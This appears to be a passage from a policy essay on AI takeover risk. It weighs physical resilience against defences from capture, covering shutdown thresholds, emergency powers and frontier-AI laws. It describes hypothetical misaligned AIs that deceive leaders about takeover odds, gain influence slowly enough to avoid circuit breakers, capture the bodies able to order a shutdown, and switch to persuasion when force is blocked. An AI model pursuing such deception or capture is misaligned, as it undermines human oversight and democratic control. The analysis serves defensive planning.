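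Rydén and colleagues suggest that disasters expose a government's failings and bring citizens together. After Mexico's 1985 earthquake, for example, the media criticised the authoritarian government's incompetence and corruption, and the ruling party had to recognise opposition groups that helped with the recovery.

The effect of a state of emergency on democracy seems to depend on why it was declared. Rydén and colleagues found lower democracy scores when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, higher scores on most measures for natural disasters, and no effect for terrorism. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively suggests that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics. It also warns that claims about such harm lack a strong basis in theory or evidence.

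Storms on islands are an exception to the pattern for natural disasters. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries with and without storms between 1950 and 2020, leaving out very large ones such as Australia. Storms lowered an island's score on a standard measure of democracy by 4.25% the following year. The researchers found no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country. A major storm can cross most of a small island, so much of the population needs help at once. Rahman and colleagues argue that citizens then accept tighter government control in return for relief.

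They give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks later, a hurricane killed 2,000 people. Trujillo organised relief quickly and imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

An AI's attack on a national power grid might affect a whole country at once, as a storm affects an island. Leaders might also treat the attack as an armed conflict, which would make it more dangerous to democracy than an ordinary flood. None of these studies covers an emergency caused by an AI, but the island results suggest that it matters who controls relief. If an AI managed the only food reserves during a long blackout, people might accept its authority in order to eat. They would have less reason to if towns and households had their own supplies.

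Better preparation could also reduce anger at the government. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, a research summary from the University of California institute IGCC, reports that repeated severe weather can contribute to democratic decline, particularly in states with limited capacity to respond. Inadequate responses make democracy less credible and unrest more likely.

However, leaders can declare an emergency without any physical disaster. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney warned that Donald Trump's emergency declaration at the southern border could lead to further democratic decline. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Indian government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Stockpiles would not have affected either decision.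 An AI that wanted its allies in government to have emergency powers could exaggerate a foreign threat, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

A shutdown would create its own emergency. Whoever controlled food and electricity during those weeks would have great power and might not give it up afterwards. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power would be inadequate. Larger stockpiles could shorten the period of emergency rule, but the law would still have to limit leaders' emergency powers and specify when those powers end.

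### Would anyone order the shutdown?

The shutdown threshold is useful only if leaders can estimate p. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection and verification, the steps that would produce an estimate. He writes that the response should work even if these steps go badly, but he also wants governments to have extremely high confidence before they take the most destructive measures.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. The officials had to work out what the attack meant for national security, but they knew it was happening, whereas a hidden takeover would give them no reason to meet.

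Suppose the true chance of a takeover is 60%, but the AI that briefs a country's leaders persuades them that it is 1%. They will not order a shutdown whether the threshold is 30% or 10%. They would have a reason to act only if C fell below 1.

Gruetzemacher's framework includes "slow capture", a form of gradual disempowerment. He recommends handling this and other accidental incidents with circuit breakers, automatic controls like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. A trading halt responds to a sudden, measurable change. An AI that gained a little influence each month might never trigger a circuit breaker, especially if it was seeking influence deliberately and knew what the controls measured.

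Even if someone raised the alarm, the AI might have captured the authority that had to respond. The most destructive measures would need approval at the highest political level, where an AI would have most reason to seek influence. Gruetzemacher suggests that a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody could coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if someone tampers with them. These safeguards would help if the AI had cut off officials' communications, but not if the officials could be reached and denied that anything was wrong.

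Less damaging shutdowns offer a partial remedy, because a country could let more bodies order one. Suppose only one office has this power, and the AI has a 50% chance of capturing it. If five bodies, such as courts and regional governments, could each order a shutdown, and the AI had the same independent chance of capturing each, its chance of capturing all five would be about 3% (0.5⁵). As with multiple approvers, this works only if the bodies have separate sources of information.

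However, five bodies would cause more false alarms than one. If each caused one every 50 years on average, the country would have an unnecessary shutdown about every ten years. The average loss would be 3 points a year if C were 30, but 1 point if C were 10. A country that had prepared for shutdowns could therefore more easily share out the power to order them.

### As dependence grows

Shutting AI down becomes more disruptive as people rely on it more. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressures to lead people to use AI in more high-stakes work and give it wider permissions. They argue that unless people manage these pressures, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or can get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong.

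Suppose C is 10 today and rises by 15% a year. After ten years it is about 40, so leaders should order a shutdown only if a takeover is more than 40% likely. After about 16 and a half years it reaches 100, and a shutdown would no longer be justified even if a takeover were certain. If preparations halved C at the start, it would reach each of these levels about five years later. Governments would have to keep adding to their preparations to stop the threshold from rising.

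C also depends on whether people or a separate system could replace the AI in its work, so physical stockpiles would not be enough. A government could test this by switching off the AI in one region for a day and recording what stopped. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the permissions that their tasks require, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Both should help keep C low.

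The indirect help from physical resilience is most dependable against coercion, because an AI has to reveal itself to make a threat. This works only if the government is still free to refuse and is protected against the worst attack the AI could carry out. Making an AI shutdown less disruptive can help against a capture if someone discovers it while an independent authority can still act and other people or systems can take over the AI's work. Deterring a capture depends on the same conditions. The argument that resilience helps by preventing crises is weaker, since most natural disasters do not seem to harm democracy and leaders can declare emergencies without a disaster.

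## Does an emphasis on resilience misdirect preparedness?

Food stores and backup power can help a government refuse a threat or order a shutdown, but they cost money and take up officials' time. Critics could therefore accept that resilience does some good and still object to making it the priority. Their charge combines three separate claims. The first, neglect, is that laws and company policies don't address takeovers that do no visible damage. The second, diversion, is that resilience draws money and attention away from defences against capture. The third, displacement, is that protection against destructive attacks pushes an AI towards persuasion and capture instead.

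### What counts as a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and lost property. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

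- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), contains the same test, as does the Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The governor of Illinois signed that act in July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois act's definition as "virtually identical" to the other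 two.

An AI that tricked banks out of $2 billion in one operation would meet this test, because theft includes theft by false pretence. An AI that lawfully managed $5 trillion for thousands of organisations would not, however much they depended on it. Nor would an AI that wrote a treasury's briefings and steered its decisions, since nobody would die and no property would disappear. An AI that won legal protection by threatening a blackout, without having to cause one, would probably fall outside the definition too. Gradual capture also may not involve a single incident to report.

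Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which have a lower threshold. Loss of control qualifies if it causes one death or bodily injury. Deception can qualify without any injury if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. This rule covers only deception of the developer, so it would not require a company to report an AI that lied to a minister.

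In California and Illinois, these reports go to emergency management agencies, whose staff specialise in disasters. In New York, they go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. A financial regulator might be better placed to notice an AI gaining economic power, although the act does not specifically require it to look for this. The office can also recommend changes to any part of the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

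Developers and courts can apply a fixed number of deaths more easily than a ban on "undue influence", which might be too vague to enforce. The laws may also help indirectly against capture. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company, and catching such a model early could prevent a takeover of any kind. A developer could also assess a quiet takeover because it might end in mass killing, as it does in *AI 2027*. But the definition gives developers no reason to consider a takeover that would leave everyone alive and their property intact.

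The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It doesn't attach a number of deaths to any of them. Providers must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Harmful manipulation includes persuading or deceiving "high-stakes decision-makers", which closely fits the trusted adviser.

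The code gives economic capture less attention. Risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power are not among the four, though the chapter includes them as examples of other risks providers should look for. The code also applies to developers, who cannot see everything that matters. A developer can count its business customers, whose number the chapter lists as a possible source of risk, but it cannot easily tell whether a customer's board still understands the AI's advice.

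The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, partly because rapid self-improvement could make it harder for people to keep control. It lists several other abilities for further research, including the ability to undermine safeguards and the ability to survive and acquire resources without human help.

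Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave the same scale of deaths and damage as an example of catastrophe, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Stix and colleagues note that the company has also committed to assessing capabilities that could help an AI "undermine human control".

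| Document | Test of harm | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss | Only as a crime that does this much harm | Only if it does this much harm; one injury is enough for an incident report |
| EU code of practice | No fixed figure | Yes, including manipulation of decision-makers | Yes |
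| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, handled elsewhere | Partly: self-improvement tracked, other abilities under research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers who study loss of control also measure it by damage. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level emergencies. Their most serious category covers permanent disasters such as human extinction. They excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", so a bloodless and permanent takeover has no clear place on the chart.

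A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define loss of control without counting casualties. Its definition covers systems that pursue unintended goals or subvert shutdown mechanisms, but also any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. Overall, the charge of neglect is largely right about the state laws, partly right about the companies, and mostly wrong about the EU code.

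### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An earlier test version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the risks the company tracked most closely, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would address it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

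OpenAI gave two reasons. Persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of them required "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited as examples its work with C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research topic in the framework. He added that other companies' frameworks also lacked it. Google DeepMind partly filled this gap five months later.

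OpenAI's definition of severe harm was probably decisive. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A takeover by persuasion could meet most of these conditions, since it would be new and irreversible, and researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are. But it would not count as severe unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did enormous economic damage.

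The alternative measures also address a narrower problem. Records of where a video came from can help voters recognise a fake, but they do little to protect them from an adviser they already know is an AI. Restrictions on lobbying and campaigning apply to customers who might misuse a model, and would not stop a misaligned model from slanting its advice for its own purposes.

Simons and colleagues mention a possible objection that talk of resilience shifts responsibility to people downstream, who then have to adjust. OpenAI's change gives this objection some support, because the company appealed to society-wide solutions when it stopped tracking a risk it could test for itself. But the company said it would keep studying persuasion. The solutions it had in mind were social rather than physical, so the case does not show that stockpiles displaced work on manipulation.

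### Has resilience drawn money away?

To show that resilience spending diverts money from defences against capture, an analyst would need to show that funding for physical resilience had risen, that funding for defences against capture had fallen or failed to grow, and that the first change had caused the second. Governments and foundations rarely publish budgets in a form that would allow this analysis.

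In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". It did not specify how much would go to each area, or how much would go to protecting against pathogens and how much to protecting against manipulation. In June 2025 the British government had announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre, mainly to protect against animal diseases. The centre's laboratories might help after an AI-enabled attack, but the government had reasons unrelated to AI for building them.

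A month later, the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The two British figures are not directly comparable, because laboratory buildings cost far more than research grants. The alignment money is also hard to assign to one route to takeover, since an AI that did what people wanted would not attempt a takeover by any route. These examples therefore can't show whether diversion has occurred.

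Resilience may not be receiving too much emphasis. Simons and colleagues write that AI safety research tends to focus on preventing harm rather than on helping society absorb it. They also cite the argument that organisations underinvest in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. Defences against capture, such as a food distributor's backup planners, also have widely spread benefits, so both they and physical resilience could be underfunded.

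*The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the retired US Army officer George Franco, shows how preparedness advice can focus mainly on physical damage. Franco recommends local stores of food, fuel and medicine, home generators, and hospitals that can work with impaired computers, but he mentions disinformation only in passing. However, one essay cannot show a trend, and parts of his advice would also make economic capture harder.

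For example, Franco wants laws to discourage relying exclusively on one technology and to promote procedures that work without computers. He also suggests that two trustworthy people approve sensitive uses of AI. He thinks Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, may not have planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart before it was hacked in 2021. Staff who could run a pipeline by hand after a cyberattack could also run it without an AI they no longer trusted. Spending on people's skills can therefore help against both problems, whereas a spare generator helps mainly against the first.

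### Metal detectors and hijackings

Research on terrorism offers the best-known evidence of displacement. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model allowed the number of attacks of one type to depend on recent attacks of every type, so they could estimate how a policy affected both the methods it targeted and the methods it didn't.

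Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, increased. Similarly, after the United States began to fortify its embassies in 1976, attacks on them fell but assassinations increased.

Metal detectors may not be the only reason hijackings fell. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back, which made Cuba a less attractive destination. Other hostage-taking increased, but the detectors could still have reduced the total harm even if they displaced some attacks.

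The comparison with AI depends on how easily an attacker can change methods. A group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can kidnap a diplomat instead of hijacking a plane, using many of the same skills. An AI that has just escaped from a laboratory cannot so easily become a minister's trusted adviser, because it would need access, time and a good reputation, and people might already be searching for it. Displacement could therefore be weaker for such an AI than for terrorists.

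It could also be stronger. An AI that already worked in many organisations would have the access it needed for capture. It could study society's defences before choosing a plan, so it might switch without first making a failed attack that would warn people. It might also pursue several routes at once, whereas a small terrorist group has to choose where to send its members.

Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack tended to rise and fall together. If an AI needed threats to complete a capture, protection against force would also hinder the capture. Displacement would occur only if the AI could replace one route with the other, and no one has observed whether a misaligned AI seeking power would do so.

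### How much protection would displacement undo?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the total risk of an AI takeover is 10%, and a programme of physical resilience reduces each part of that risk as follows.

| Route | Risk before (points) | Share removed | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 5 | 60% | 3.00 |
| Coercive | 2 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Non-destructive | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
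| Total | 10 | | 3.95 |

The programme appears to reduce the risk by 3.95 points. But 3.8 of those points come from blocking destructive and coercive takeovers, and an AI might try something else. Let r be the share of this blocked risk that returns as non-destructive takeover. If D, C and N are the original destructive, coercive and non-destructive risks, the net gain is:

gain = (1 − r) × (0.6D + 0.4C) + 0.05N

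If half of the blocked risk returns, the gain is 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.15 = 2.05 points, and the total risk falls to 7.95 points instead of 6.05. Society would still be safer overall, but non-destructive takeover would grow from 30% of the total risk to about 60%, so society would need different defences from then on.

The next table varies the original split and the amount of displacement.

| Original split (destructive / coercive / non-destructive) | Gain if nothing returns | Gain if half returns | Gain if 90% returns |
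|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 5.25 | 2.65 | 0.57 |
| 5 / 2 / 3 | 3.95 | 2.05 | 0.53 |
| 2 / 1 / 7 | 1.95 | 1.15 | 0.51 |

Without displacement, the programme's benefit is nearly three times as large in the top row as in the bottom row. With 90% displacement, the benefit is about half a point in every row. If an AI could switch routes easily, people who disagree about which route is most likely may therefore be arguing about the less important question.

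The size of r depends on how good the AI's next-best plan is. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success with a destructive attack and a 20% chance with a capture, so it chooses the attack. Resilience then cuts the attack's chance by 60%, to 12%, and the AI switches to capture, which still has a 20% chance. Resilience removed 18 percentage points and switching restored 8, so r is 8/18, or about 44%. If the capture had offered a 29% chance, r would have been about 94%. Even an AI that always switches ends up worse off, because resilience has forced it to abandon its best plan.

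This reasoning fails if the AI is in a hurry. An impatient AI might choose a quick attack with a 30% chance of success over a slow capture with a 50% chance. If better defences led it to choose the slow capture instead, they would raise the risk of takeover from 30% to 50%. However, an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may be unable to wait, and a slow plan gives people more time to discover it. Resilience could make a takeover more likely, but only if the AI is able to wait and would otherwise have attacked quickly.

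### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, arguing that this would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that would be useful whether or not their forecast is right.

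They also argue that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it may be impossible to tell from the request whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can see that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers, and it can block links to fake websites. These defences work against any model, including models without safeguards.

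Their idea of resilience includes stockpiles, but also protecting a free press and fair labour markets, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Most of these would help people notice or resist a capture. Their warning about single points of failure also applies to the ten food distributors that all depend on one AI. Emphasising resilience in their sense would not neglect capture, though emphasising physical resilience might.

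Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where they assume that people will stay in control. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The later contests with debaters and canvassers hardly test this prediction, because they concerned policy opinions and small donations. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to adopt AI slowly for high-stakes work. The Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI makes that expectation somewhat less certain.

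Another defence is that the risk calculation leaves out most of the benefits of resilience. Clean indoor air would reduce ordinary flu, and backup power would help after a storm. These measures would also limit the damage from a terrorist who misused a model or from a faulty software update. If these benefits alone justify the cost, governments should pay for the measures even if r is 100%. The argument about takeover then matters only for spending beyond what these benefits justify.

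Physical resilience is also easier to agree on. Voters understand blackouts, and governments already have agencies that prepare for them. Legislators can support local food stockpiles without believing that an AI might seek power. Limits on officials' use of AI are harder to pass because they would slow programmes that the same governments are promoting. Preparedness could therefore become unbalanced, since the measures that attract the least opposition are not necessarily the ones that reduce the most risk.

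Uncertainty about which route is most likely also favours having some physical resilience. Someone who weighted the three splits in the table equally and expected half of the blocked risk to return would estimate a gain of 1.95 points. Even in the least favourable split, the gain would be more than a point. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to rely on physical resilience alone, because every split includes non-destructive takeover and the programme removes only a twentieth of that risk.

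### What a balanced portfolio would add

Suppose a government moved half of the programme's money to defences against persuasion and capture. It would probably fund the best physical measures first, so halving their money should reduce their effect by less than half. Assume the remaining physical measures remove 40% of the destructive risk and 25% of the coercive risk, and the new defences stop 40% of non-destructive takeovers, including those by AIs that have switched.

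With the original split of 5, 2 and 3, the physical measures block 2.5 points. If nothing returns, the new defences remove another 1.2 points, for a total gain of 3.7. This is slightly worse than the 3.95 points from physical resilience alone. If half of the blocked risk returns, the non-destructive risk rises to 4.25 points and the new defences remove 1.7 of them. The gain is then:

2.5 − 1.25 + 1.7 = 2.95 points

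Physical resilience alone gains 2.05 points in this case, or about 2.15 if its 5% reduction also applies to AIs that switch. The balanced programme is therefore much better when displacement is substantial and only slightly worse when there is none.

No study has measured the effect of the new defences, so the assumption that they stop 40% of captures could easily be too optimistic. But if half of the blocked risk returns, the balanced programme beats physical resilience alone as long as the new defences stop more than about 21% of non-destructive takeovers. If none returns, they would have to stop about 48%.

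Much of the additional money would pay for people, including staff who can do essential work without AI, auditors who do not rely on it, and regulatory staff who enforce limits on dependence on a single model. Drills in which organisations operate without AI would be especially good value because they would also prepare people for cyberattacks and a deliberate shutdown.

Changes to the law could be small. States could keep their death and damage thresholds and add a duty to report serious deception of customers or public officials, even when nobody has died. California could include the definition of catastrophic risk in its annual review. Developers could test whether their models manipulate decision-makers, as the EU code already expects of companies that follow it.

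Governments and foundations could also publish their spending on AI resilience by threat, with separate figures for biological attacks, infrastructure, manipulation and institutional capture. Some projects would fit more than one category, but even rough figures would let others check for diversion.
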